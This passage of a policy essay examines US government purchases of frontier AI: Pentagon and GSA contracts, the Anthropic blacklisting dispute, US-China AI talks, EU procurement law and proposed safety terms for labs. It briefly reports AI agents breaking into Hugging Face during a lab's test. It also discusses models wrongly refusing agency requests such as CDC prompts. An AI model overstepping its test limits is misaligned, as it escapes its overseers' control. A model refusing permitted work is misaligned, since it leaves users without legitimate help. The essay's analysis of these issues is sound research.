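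Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since become more worried about humans losing control of AI. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

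### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss these dangers. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Former American officials argued that the talks would help the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

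During Xi's state visit in late September, the US and China announced that the dialogue would meet by November and that they would set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave much the same account as the White House. But it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

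Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into a network in either country could trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that what they share matters, because in its model the danger rises when teams learn how capable their rivals are. A team that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. Sharing a good safety test carries much less of that danger.

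Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

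None of these agreements limits how fast either country trains more powerful models, so they are not yet an alternative to staying ahead, and they may not become one soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. In terms of the two-state example, the talks might make each government more confident that the other would hold back, but they include no penalty for cheating.

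Still, the talks are evidence that China is willing to discuss limits. The necessity argument also requires the United States to have seriously tried to find a safer way, and Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A government that rejects international regulation cannot justify the spending by saying that regulation was unavailable.

American officials could fairly reply that a Chinese promise would be worthless unless they could check it. Katzke and Futerman think checking would be possible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems too optimistic because the same companies sell office chatbots and train the most capable models. But inspectors might be able to check something narrower, such as the use of the largest data centers.

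### Buying finished models or paying for speed

The security case is strongest for buying finished models for defensive use. If Chinese hackers use AI to look for holes in the Pentagon's software, American engineers have a good reason to use it to find the holes first. They need a capable model for that, but they don't need the labs to build the next one any sooner. This claim of ordinary necessity is plausible without appeal to a supreme emergency.

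Paying the labs to develop AI faster is much harder to justify. The government would have to show that the extra speed makes its citizens safer, even though it may provoke China to speed up too and leave less time for safety work. The 2025 agreements partly pay for faster development, since one of their stated aims was to refine the labs' models.

Hegseth's 30-day rule makes the distinction less clear. It applies to models the labs have already released, but it rewards a lab for having something new to sell. It also leaves little time for checks such as network authorization, which Parham said had taken two of the labs more than a year.

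The rule fits poorly with Hegseth's own account of how the race will be won, which stresses how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and learn to use it. If that matters most, a well-tested model that soldiers understand could be more useful than a newer one they don't. Being a few months behind might be a serious weakness in some fields, such as cyber defense, but that is a reason to update faster only in those fields.

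The civilian deals need a different defense, because using Gemini to summarize a report at the Department of Education doesn't protect anyone from China. The government could say that such sales help American labs stay ahead, but it would then be defending the purchases as a way to fund faster development. If the sales contribute very little to development, they add little danger but also do little to keep the country ahead.

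A taxpayer could accept the security argument for a tool that protects military networks but reject it for a contract that helps a lab train its next model. She would have no reason to feel complicit in buying the tool, though she might still object to funding the training. Because the contracts are heavily redacted, it is difficult for her to know how much of the money goes to each.

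## The view that states may buy only on stricter terms

On a middle view, a government may buy from frontier AI labs but should ask more of them than an ordinary customer would. A dentist who uses ChatGPT to write appointment reminders doesn't need to know how OpenAI tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the US government does, and it should refuse to buy if the answer is bad. Since buying is not wrong in itself on this view, citizens could be complicit only if their government bought without proper conditions.

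### Why a state might owe more than a private buyer

There are five main reasons for treating the government differently from the dentist, and each relies on a premise that someone could reject.

Taxpayers, unlike the dentist's patients, can't go elsewhere if they dislike what their money buys. On this view, a government that takes money by force must therefore spend it with special care, much as a man may gamble with his own savings but not with an inheritance he manages for his niece. This might mean that officials need good evidence that a purchase is safe. The standard can't be every taxpayer's approval, because a pacifist could then stop the government from buying rifles. The argument has little force when the price is $0.42 per agency, because so little tax money is spent.

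Officials also act in the name of everyone, including people who voted against them. The premise is that anyone who acts for others should avoid implicating them in serious wrongs they haven't agreed to. Lawford-Smith would reject this reason because she denies that the government acts in ordinary citizens' names, but she could support strict terms on other grounds.

The government that buys from the labs also makes the rules they have to follow. The premise is that a regulator should not come to depend on the companies it regulates. A restaurant inspector shouldn't accept free dinners from the places she inspects, because she would then have a reason to overlook violations. The Pentagon already had this problem by February 2026. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be hugely disruptive.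 Stricter contracts would help less here than separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

A private firm must not harm people, but it usually has no duty to stop other firms from harming them. A state does have a duty to protect life, and the premise is that this duty still applies when the state buys goods and services. Critics could reply that the state should protect people by passing laws, which would also bind labs that never sell to it. That is a good reason to prefer laws, but it doesn't justify buying without conditions until lawmakers pass them, just as a lack of scaffolding regulations doesn't justify a city hiring a firm whose scaffolding keeps collapsing.

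The government's size matters too. OpenAI would not delay a model for more testing at a dentist's request, but it might at the federal government's. The premise is that those who can make a dangerous market safer without undue burden should do so. Global NAPs' *Public procurement*, a guide to human rights in government purchasing, adds that stricter terms create a "level playing field" for suppliers that try to respect rights. Under such terms, a lab that spent three months on safety tests would not lose the sale to one that skipped them.

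There is some evidence that the Pentagon has this power, although it has used it to loosen restrictions. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. An official admitted that the quarrel with Anthropic had helped the department show those labs what it would expect in their own talks. However, a very large bank might have similar influence, so this reason applies to all big buyers, not just states.

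The duty to protect life is the most persuasive of these grounds for strict terms. Private buyers don't have it to the same degree, it doesn't depend on the price, and it concerns the danger that critics of the race worry about.

### The UN principles on state purchases

Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, set out what states and companies should do about human-rights abuses connected with business. Under Principle 1, a state must take appropriate steps to protect people in its territory from abuses by companies. It isn't automatically responsible for what a company does, but it may breach its obligations if it fails to take those steps. Principles 4 to 6 cover the state's own dealings with companies:

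| Principle | Which companies it covers | What the state should do | Does it fit the AI deals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Those the state owns, controls or substantially supports | Take additional steps, such as requiring human-rights due diligence | Doubtful, since the labs are private and paying for a service may not count as support |
| 5 | Those that provide services for the state that may affect human rights | Oversee them adequately, including through independent monitoring | Yes for surveillance or targeting, less clearly for drafting memos |
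| 6 | Any that the state does business with | Promote respect for human rights, including through contract terms | Yes |

The principle that most clearly covers the AI deals is also the least demanding, since a government could claim to "promote" human rights by adding a paragraph to a contract. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission interprets the duty more strictly. It told a UN committee that public authorities "must ensure" respect for human rights wherever they do business with companies. But Ruggie states that the principles create no new obligations in international law.

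His commentary on Principle 4 resembles the argument about compulsion. He writes that the more a company relies on "statutory authority or taxpayer support", the stronger the case for making sure it respects human rights. By that reasoning, the government should set stricter terms when it pays a lab to refine its models than when it buys a nearly free subscription.

Ruggie uses "due diligence" to mean that a company should find out what harm it is causing or might cause, act on what it finds and report on it. This includes harm that may never happen, so it could cover the risk of an AI catastrophe. He judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone could put it right. Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three measures, though that doesn't settle how much a very small chance of it should count.

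### The case against special conditions

Opponents of special conditions can also appeal to the duty to protect life. A dentist who dislikes the terms can do without AI, but an army may have to fight an enemy that uses it. In the appeals court's September ruling, Judge Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, the same court had refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it heard the case because, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained vital technology during a war.

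Unwanted refusals happen. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But soldiers under fire could not wait for a fix. Safety tests before a sale would not cause such refusals, though they could delay the armed forces' access to a useful model for months.

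Conditions also cost money and can narrow the choice of suppliers. Baker Botts, a law firm, warned in March 2026 that strict federal terms could drive away leading AI companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, leaving the government with less capable ones. The Pentagon guaranteed each lab only $2 million under the 2025 agreements. If an outside safety test cost $5 million, a lab might decide the contract wasn't worth it, and the government would lose both the model and its influence over the lab. But the labs offered their products to civilian agencies for a dollar or less, so they evidently want the government as a customer for reasons besides immediate revenue, and they might accept tougher terms than the size of the contracts suggests.

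### Whether the law should be the only limit on use

The Pentagon's main objection is to terms that restrict its own conduct. Its argument for any-lawful-use terms runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, elected lawmakers should decide what the government may do.
2. The country already has laws on surveillance and rules on autonomous weapons.
3. A company that adds its own limits puts its judgment in place of the lawmakers', and voters can't remove its board.

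*Conclusion: a company that sells AI to the government should allow every lawful use.*

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told reporters that the surveillance laws had been "run through the democratic process", according to Breaking Defense. He later wrote that the department would always obey the law but would not bend to "the whims of any one for-profit tech company", quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), called it worrying that companies were making decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

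An obvious reply is that the government doesn't have to sign. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that usage restrictions are "extremely common" and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another seller. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument to the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Similarly, a printer who turns down a government leaflet hasn't taken control of government communications. The reply is convincing as long as there are other suppliers. If one lab were far ahead, or if every lab imposed the same limit, company policy could determine what the government was able to do.

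The second premise is weaker than it looks if Amodei is right that lawmakers did not foresee AI surveillance. The law lets a police officer watch people on a public street, but it doesn't follow that lawmakers would let a machine watch every street at once and record everyone it saw. If they have never considered the question, a company that refuses to help isn't overruling them. The requirement that AI companies accept any-lawful-use terms also came from an order by Hegseth, not from Congress.

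Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the military had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. If so, Anthropic's limits should have made little difference to the Pentagon. Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, the limits had not held back the armed forces' use of its models.

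The Pentagon's best answer is that someone has to interpret the limits. People can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and officials don't want to argue about that with a company in an emergency. This is a strong objection to requiring the company's approval case by case, but a much weaker one if both sides define the limit in advance and leave disputes to a court.

### Use terms and development terms

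A contract can set use terms, which limit what the government does with a finished model, or development terms, which set conditions on how the lab trains, tests and releases its models. In car hire, a company sets a use term when it forbids customers to race its cars, and a customer sets a development term by insisting that the cars pass a crash test.

| | Use terms | Development terms |
|---|---|---|
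| Whose conduct they govern | The government's | The lab's |
| Examples | No mass surveillance, or permission for any lawful use | Outside tests before release, incident reports, a pause in training after a failed test |
| Main danger they address | Misuse by the government | Accidents and loss of control as labs race |

The 2026 dispute was about how the government could use the models, and neither of Anthropic's limits would have made a lab test its next model for longer. Someone who objects to the contracts because of the race therefore needs them to include terms on how labs develop models.

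Some cases are less clear, because labs also train models to refuse certain requests. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the appeals court stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". The draft OpenAI contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates", which would have affected how OpenAI built them, but only so that the military could use them more freely. One way to classify a term is to ask whether it would still matter if the government never used the model. Better protection against theft would still matter, but a lower refusal rate for the military would not.

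The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it, but only after the lab has trained it. Tests at that stage would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. To make the race safer, the government would need terms that apply while a lab is still developing a model.

In the 2025 agreements, the labs promised to forecast the risks of their next models, but a forecast doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a dangerous model. The redacted passages may contain stronger terms, so citizens can't tell whether the agreements meet the middle view's standard.

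### Whether a government can reject one and demand the other

A government that refuses a lab's conditions and then imposes its own may seem hypocritical. GSA proposed something like this in a draft contract clause. According to Baker Botts, the clause would override sellers' usage policies and require sellers to disclose their training methods and submit to government tests.

The combination is consistent if it rests on the idea that public authorities, not companies, should decide what dangers the public must accept. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" then supports development terms. If those executives shouldn't decide how the military uses AI, it is hard to see why they should decide how much risk of catastrophe everyone else must bear.

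Other reasons for rejecting use terms fit less well with demanding development terms. Hegseth also wants fewer restrictions because they slow the armed forces down, but safety tests would do the same. Officials also cannot rely on a buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers, because a lab could claim the same freedom to refuse certain uses. They would be inconsistent if they appealed to public authority when a lab objected to surveillance, then to the free market when a citizen asked for safety tests.

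The appeal to public authority also implies requirements for the government. An official who writes safety conditions into a contract is not an elected lawmaker either, although she works for people whom voters can remove. That may be enough for a single purchase, but Congress should set the rules for the whole industry. If a government won't let companies limit its use of AI, courts and legislators need to be able to find out what it is doing. The more it hides from them, the stronger the case for letting labs keep some limits of their own.

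## Ethical and green procurement as models

Governments have long used their purchases to pursue aims besides good value. A city might buy only recycled paper, or require the firm that cleans its offices to pay union wages. Officials call this ethical public procurement, or green procurement when the aim is environmental. A government that wanted to set conditions on how frontier AI labs develop their systems could learn from this practice, because courts have ruled on which purchasing conditions are lawful and economists have studied whether these conditions change what companies do.

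### Four points at which a buyer can set conditions

Under Directive 2014/24, the main EU law on government purchasing, a buyer can set conditions at four points. The examples below are illustrations.

| Point in the purchase | Buying office coffee | Buying a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bid | Exclude firms convicted of using child labor | Exclude a lab that hid a serious incident from an earlier customer |
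| What the buyer specifies | Coffee grown without certain pesticides | A model that an outside body has tested for dangerous abilities |
| How the buyer scores bids | Extra points for paying growers a minimum price | Extra points for tougher tests |
| How the winner performs the contract | Deliveries in low-emission vans | Incident reports and tests of each new version |

A bid that doesn't meet the specification loses however cheap it is, while one that does badly on a single scoring criterion can still win on price. Contract performance conditions bind only the winner, and the buyer may already depend on the product by the time it discovers a breach. Exclusion is the harshest option because it punishes a company for its past, so the directive generally lets excluded firms return if they can show that they have put things right.

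### The EU's link rule

Conditions in a contract's specification, scoring or performance terms must be linked to what the government is buying. They can cover how the product is made, even if this leaves no trace in the product. Recital 97, part of the directive's preamble, gives the example of fair-trade goods, whose producers receive a minimum price. But it rules out conditions on "general corporate policy". A council may therefore require fair-trade coffee, but not a supplier with a social responsibility policy.

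The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line in a case about coffee machines. In 2008, the Dutch province of North Holland sought a supplier for the machines and their contents, and asked for products with the Max Havelaar fair-trade label or the EKO organic label. The European Commission sued the Netherlands, and in 2012 the judges held that the province could award points for fair-trade origin, but that it should have described the standards it wanted and accepted any product that met them, whatever its label. They also faulted a requirement that bidders show they were socially responsible businesses, partly because it was too vague.

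An Austrian case, *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), is closer to the situation of the AI labs. A public buyer of electricity gave 45% of the points for renewable power. The court accepted the weighting but rejected how the buyer applied it. The buyer had rewarded bidders for renewable electricity beyond what it needed, which would go to other customers, and it had no way to check their claims.

By these standards, many terms on training and testing would probably pass. A lab usually trains a model once and sells it to many customers, so safety tests during training are part of how it makes the product that the government buys. A requirement to protect the model's weights from theft would pass for the same reason. A requirement to have a general AI safety policy would probably fail under recital 97. A demand that the lab pause all its frontier training would probably fail too, because it would affect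 models the government isn't buying, much as the Austrian buyer's criterion covered other people's electricity.

A contract that includes the lab's future models could go further, since the next model would be part of the purchase. But if a lab trains a model and uses it only internally, there is no purchase for a condition to relate to. This gap is serious because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in involve no customer.

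The link rule is sensible because without it, officials could reward a favored firm for having the right policies or punish another for its politics. But it also means a buyer can do little about a company's conduct outside the contract, where much of the race takes place.

### Labor clauses and the limits of American law

The best-known treaty on ethical procurement is the International Labour Organization's Convention 94 of 1949. In countries that ratify it, many public contracts must guarantee workers wages and hours at least as good as those normal for the same work in the district. Governments must also require records and inspections, and penalize firms that break the terms, for example by withholding contracts. The United States has not ratified the convention, although its Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 sets a similar rule on wages for federal construction. The inspections are as useful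 a precedent for AI as the wage rules, because a government can't rely on a lab's promise to test carefully if nobody checks the testing.

Convention 94 protects only the people who work on the contract. American presidents have sometimes gone further. From 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, Executive Order 11246 prohibited most federal contractors from discriminating against any employee, including those who did no government work. A condition on all of a lab's training runs would be similarly broad. However, presidents need legal authority for such conditions. Several federal courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that his power to make purchasing more efficient probably did not authorize it.

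Federal law also limits how American states can use procurement. In 1996, Massachusetts restricted state agencies' purchases from companies doing business with Burma, then under military rule. Such a company could usually win a contract only if its bid was more than 10% cheaper than its rivals'. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president power to adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it interfered with that power. Massachusetts argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The court had already rejected a similar defense in 1986 from Wisconsin, which had refused to buy from firms that repeatedly broke federal labor law.

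California could therefore probably ask for safety tests on a chatbot it buys for its own staff. Its legal position would be weaker if it boycotted every lab that sold to a particular country, or used its purchases to punish conduct that Congress already regulates. Both cases depended on an act of Congress, so a president's dislike of state AI rules would probably not be enough to defeat them.

### Whether conditions change what companies do

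A lawful condition may still achieve nothing, but some of the best evidence that purchasing rules can influence a whole market comes from construction. In *Government green procurement spillovers*, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) compared California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction, with similar cities that had no such rule. Using data from 2001 to 2008, they counted how many private developers registered buildings under the standard.

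Private developers adopted LEED more often in cities that had the rules, even though the rules didn't apply to them. More local building professionals also became accredited in the standard. The cities' business probably made it worthwhile for architects and suppliers to learn LEED, which made it easier for everyone else to use. Greener cities might have had greener developers even without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel used several statistical methods to deal with this problem, but such methods can't remove it completely.

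Swedish research is less encouraging. Sofia Lundberg and colleagues (2015), in *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, studied whether environmental requirements in public cleaning contracts affected which firms chose to bid. If the requirements were demanding, some firms would change their methods to win the work and others would stay away. Lundberg and colleagues found at most a weak effect on firms' behavior.

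A requirement changes little if firms already meet it. Suppose ten firms bid for a cleaning contract and nine already use approved detergents. A rule requiring approved detergents can change at most one firm, and that firm may simply not bid. But a rule so strict that all ten stay away changes nothing either. In *Is environmental policy by public procurement effective?* (2016), Lundberg and two colleagues also argue that a requirement has to go beyond what firms would do anyway.

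LEED had two advantages that an AI buyer would need to copy. Outsiders certified each building, and the skills architects learned on public work were useful on private work too. Frontier AI has no equally settled standard for catastrophic risk, though steady government demand could help model-testing companies develop one. The tests would also have to cover the model that a lab sells to everyone. Otherwise, the lab could satisfy the government by adding safeguards to a special federal version and go on training the underlying model as before.

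### The AI terms that governments already use

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, sets AI purchasing policy for civilian agencies. In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), it told agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, prefer American AI and control how vendors use government data. In M-26-04 (December 2025), it told them to require language models to be truthful and politically neutral, and to obtain documents such as the seller's usage policy and a summary of how the model works. Neither memorandum requires labs to test for catastrophic risk before training or releasing a model.

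GSA, the agency behind the OneGov deals, turned much of this policy into a standard contract clause. It released the first draft on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use a seller's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies", but would not have required sellers to retrain their models. A lab could no longer have relied on its usage policy to prevent surveillance, but it could have kept any reluctance its model had learned in training.

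Companies objected, and in June GSA dropped the any-lawful-use license. Under the revised draft, the government could use the model only for the work described in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also said that sellers did not have to disclose their source code, model weights or trade secrets. This protects labs from leaks but makes it harder for the government to check how they trained a model.

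GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause doesn't cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, which GSA did not make.

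Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause still overrides a seller's commercial terms where the two conflict. A lab that wants to prohibit a use would therefore be wise to exclude it in the contract rather than rely on its standard terms of service.

Four of the final clause's provisions come closest to catastrophic risk:

| What the clause provides | What it could do about catastrophic risk |
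|---|---|
| The government may run automated tests for "safety", among other things | Could reveal dangerous abilities, but only if officials look for them, and only after training |
| The seller must report a material weakening of safeguards within seven days | Could warn the buyer, but would not prevent the change |
| The government may suspend use of the model at any time | Would stop federal use, but not training or other sales |
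| The seller must report a security incident within 72 hours if it may affect government data | Would miss many accidents during a lab's own tests |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) contains the first three, and MeriTalk's report contains the fourth. Under the incident rule, a lab whose agents broke into another company during a test would have to report this only if the incident involved a model used under the contract and put government data at risk.

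The clause also passes fewer duties to subcontractors than the first draft did, and now binds them only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is reasonable if the aim is to protect data, but the danger of the race comes from the companies that train the models. If a contractor ran a lab's model on its own servers, the lab might never touch government data and so owe the government nothing under the clause. Yet only the lab could change how it trains the model. BSA, a software industry group, similarly complained that most of the requirements concerned measures that only a model's original developer controls. Development terms would therefore have to bind the lab, even when someone else makes the sale.

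The European Commission has supported model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems, and using them is voluntary. The full set follows the EU's AI Act and covers matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. In the act, "high-risk" mostly refers to uses that could harm people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications. The clauses therefore suit a city buying a hiring tool better than one worried about the next frontier model. Separate rules in the act directly bind the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

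### Scoring bids at token prices

A safety criterion can have almost no influence when prices are very low. Suppose two labs bid for a contract, and the department awards up to 70 points for price and 30 for safety. It calculates the price points as 70 × (lowest price ÷ the bidder's price), so the cheapest bid gets all 70. The two labs and their safety results are invented.

| | Price | Price points | Safety result | Safety points | Total |
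|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | $1.00 | 29.4 | 90% | 27 | 56.4 |
| Careless lab | $0.42 | 70 | 20% | 6 | 76 |

The careless lab wins by almost 20 points, and the department saves 58 cents. The formula uses only the ratio of the prices, so the scores would be the same for bids of $100 million and $42 million. The department would then at least have a substantial saving to weigh against safety.

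The department could give price less weight, and the careful lab would win if price counted for less than about 55 points and safety for the rest. A better solution is to count everything the department would spend. If each system needed $200,000 of staff training and security checks, the total costs would be $200,001 and $200,000.42. Both labs would get almost all 70 price points, and the careful lab would win by 97 to 76. The department could also require a safety result of at least 60%, which would exclude the careless lab before anyone compared prices.

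As another safeguard, EU buyers must ask a bidder to explain a price that looks abnormally low. In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020), a company had offered a Slovenian ministry free access to a legal database. The Court of Justice held that the ministry should have asked for an explanation instead of rejecting the bid automatically. A lab making such an offer could reply that it wanted users or a good reference, and the buyer would then at least know what it was giving in return.

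GSA did not choose a single winner for its OneGov deals, but an agency could make the same mistake when it chooses among those deals. Metered prices reduce the problem because differences in price then affect what the agency spends.

### A specimen set of development terms

A government that wanted its contracts to make the race safer could start with the following terms:

| What the lab agrees to | How the government checks |
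|---|---|
| An outside tester examines each new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, before release | The tester reports directly to the government, which repeats some of the tests |
| Before training a model, the lab writes down which test results would make it pause | The lab gives the government this list in advance, and the tester compares it with results at agreed stages of training |
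| The lab follows a dated test plan and does not cut it short to meet a launch date | An auditor compares the plan with the lab's records |
| The lab reports within 72 hours if a model breaks the limits set for a test, even if no government data is at risk | The auditor inspects a sample of test logs, and the lab's staff can contact the government in confidence |
| The lab protects its model weights from theft | Government specialists try to steal a dummy copy each year |

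The EU's link rule would limit these terms to the models that the government is buying and their successors under the contract. A government probably could not require an incident report about a model that the lab never meant to sell. An American agency might have more freedom, but it would still need legal authority to make demands about a lab's other work.

The terms need not conflict with Hegseth's 30-day rule, because most of these checks would happen before a lab releases a model. The checks would delay the release, which is a disadvantage if a rival is close behind.

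A pause rule would do more than the other terms to slow a dangerous training run, but it is also the easiest to evade. A lab could set limits so high that no model would ever reach them. The government would need experts who could reject weak limits, and would have to be willing to lose the contract over them. Testing would also be expensive. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) warned in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* that the strict terms of the March draft could keep out smaller companies. To avoid this, the government could apply the specimen terms only to labs that train the most capable models.

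The penalty for a breach has to matter to a lab that charges the government almost nothing. If a contract is terminated for cause, GSA's final clause caps the seller's liability for the cost of shutting down its system at 25% of the affected order, which is 25 cents on a $1 order. Suspending the lab from all federal sales would be a much stronger penalty if government customers are worth more to it than the fees they pay.

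## What government deals give the labs

A citizen can't be complicit in the AI race through her government's purchases unless those purchases helped the labs or could have helped them. Money is the most obvious form of help, but probably not the most important. A cheap deal can bring a lab users who stay when the price goes up, and investors and other customers may take any deal as a sign that the government trusts the company.

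### Contract money and revenue

If all four Pentagon agreements run for two years, as Anthropic's does, the $200 million ceiling on each comes to an average of $100 million a year. The table compares that sum with what each company was earning around July 2025, when the Pentagon made the awards.

| Company | Approximate yearly revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion | 0.03% |
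| OpenAI | $10 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic | $5.5 billion | 1.8% |
| xAI | $0.5 billion | 20% |

Anthropic's figure is four times its revenue for July to September 2025, which was $1.38 billion according to Exame's *Receita da Anthropic salta 12 vezes, para US$ 17 bilhões* (2026). Alphabet's is its 2024 revenue, and OpenAI's is the annual revenue rate it announced in June 2025. xAI's is a 2025 forecast that Bloomberg reported that month.

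xAI is the one lab for which the full amount would have been a large share of revenue. But Bloomberg also reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, so $100 million would have kept it going for three days. The Pentagon guaranteed it only $2 million. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which was worth around $1.8 trillion when it listed on the stock market in June 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

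The comparison also depends heavily on the date. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so $100 million would have been about a quarter of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $100 million would have been about 0.15% of a year's revenue. The Pentagon made its award in 2025. Had it done so a year earlier, critics could reasonably have said that the government was propping up a young company.

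The sum is even smaller next to Anthropic's costs. The company has promised to pay about $69.8 billion over the twelve months from September 2026, mostly for computing, and $100 million would cover roughly half a day of that. It also has plenty of cash. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes its offering documents as saying that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. It still had almost $132 billion of cash and short-term investments. An extra $100 million is unlikely to speed up a company with that much unspent money, particularly if it is limited by chips rather than money.

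These percentages show whether a lab depends on the government, not what the money could buy. A hundred million dollars would pay 200 good engineers $500,000 each, and a team that size can do a lot. But the agreements pay for particular work, so some of the money goes to staff who build military prototypes and attend exercises instead of training the next model.

Anthropic's offering documents also give a rough idea of how much it could earn from governments altogether, but only a loose one. No single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.3 billion, so this rules out very little. The federal government's total could be higher still, since Anthropic could count each agency as a separate customer. Government sales are harder to estimate because agencies can also buy Claude through cloud providers, which accounted for 48% of revenue, according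 to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

Judging by customer numbers, businesses seem to matter far more to Anthropic than governments do. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. MeriTalk reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. Even if all of them spent that much, they would make up only about 4% of those customers, although a few could be spending very large amounts.

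The newer civilian deals could eventually bring in more than the Pentagon agreement. If Anthropic's estimate of $1 billion in savings implies $1.5 billion in payments, and agencies spread those over the 27 months to January 2029, the company would receive about $670 million a year. That is nearly seven times the yearly maximum under the Pentagon agreement, but only about 1% of what Anthropic was earning by the third quarter of 2026.

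### What happened when Anthropic lost the Pentagon

If Anthropic had depended on government business, its revenue should have fallen after President Trump issued his order in February 2026 and the Pentagon excluded the company.

Instead, Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by around the beginning of June, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company's published accounts are consistent with this growth, with revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

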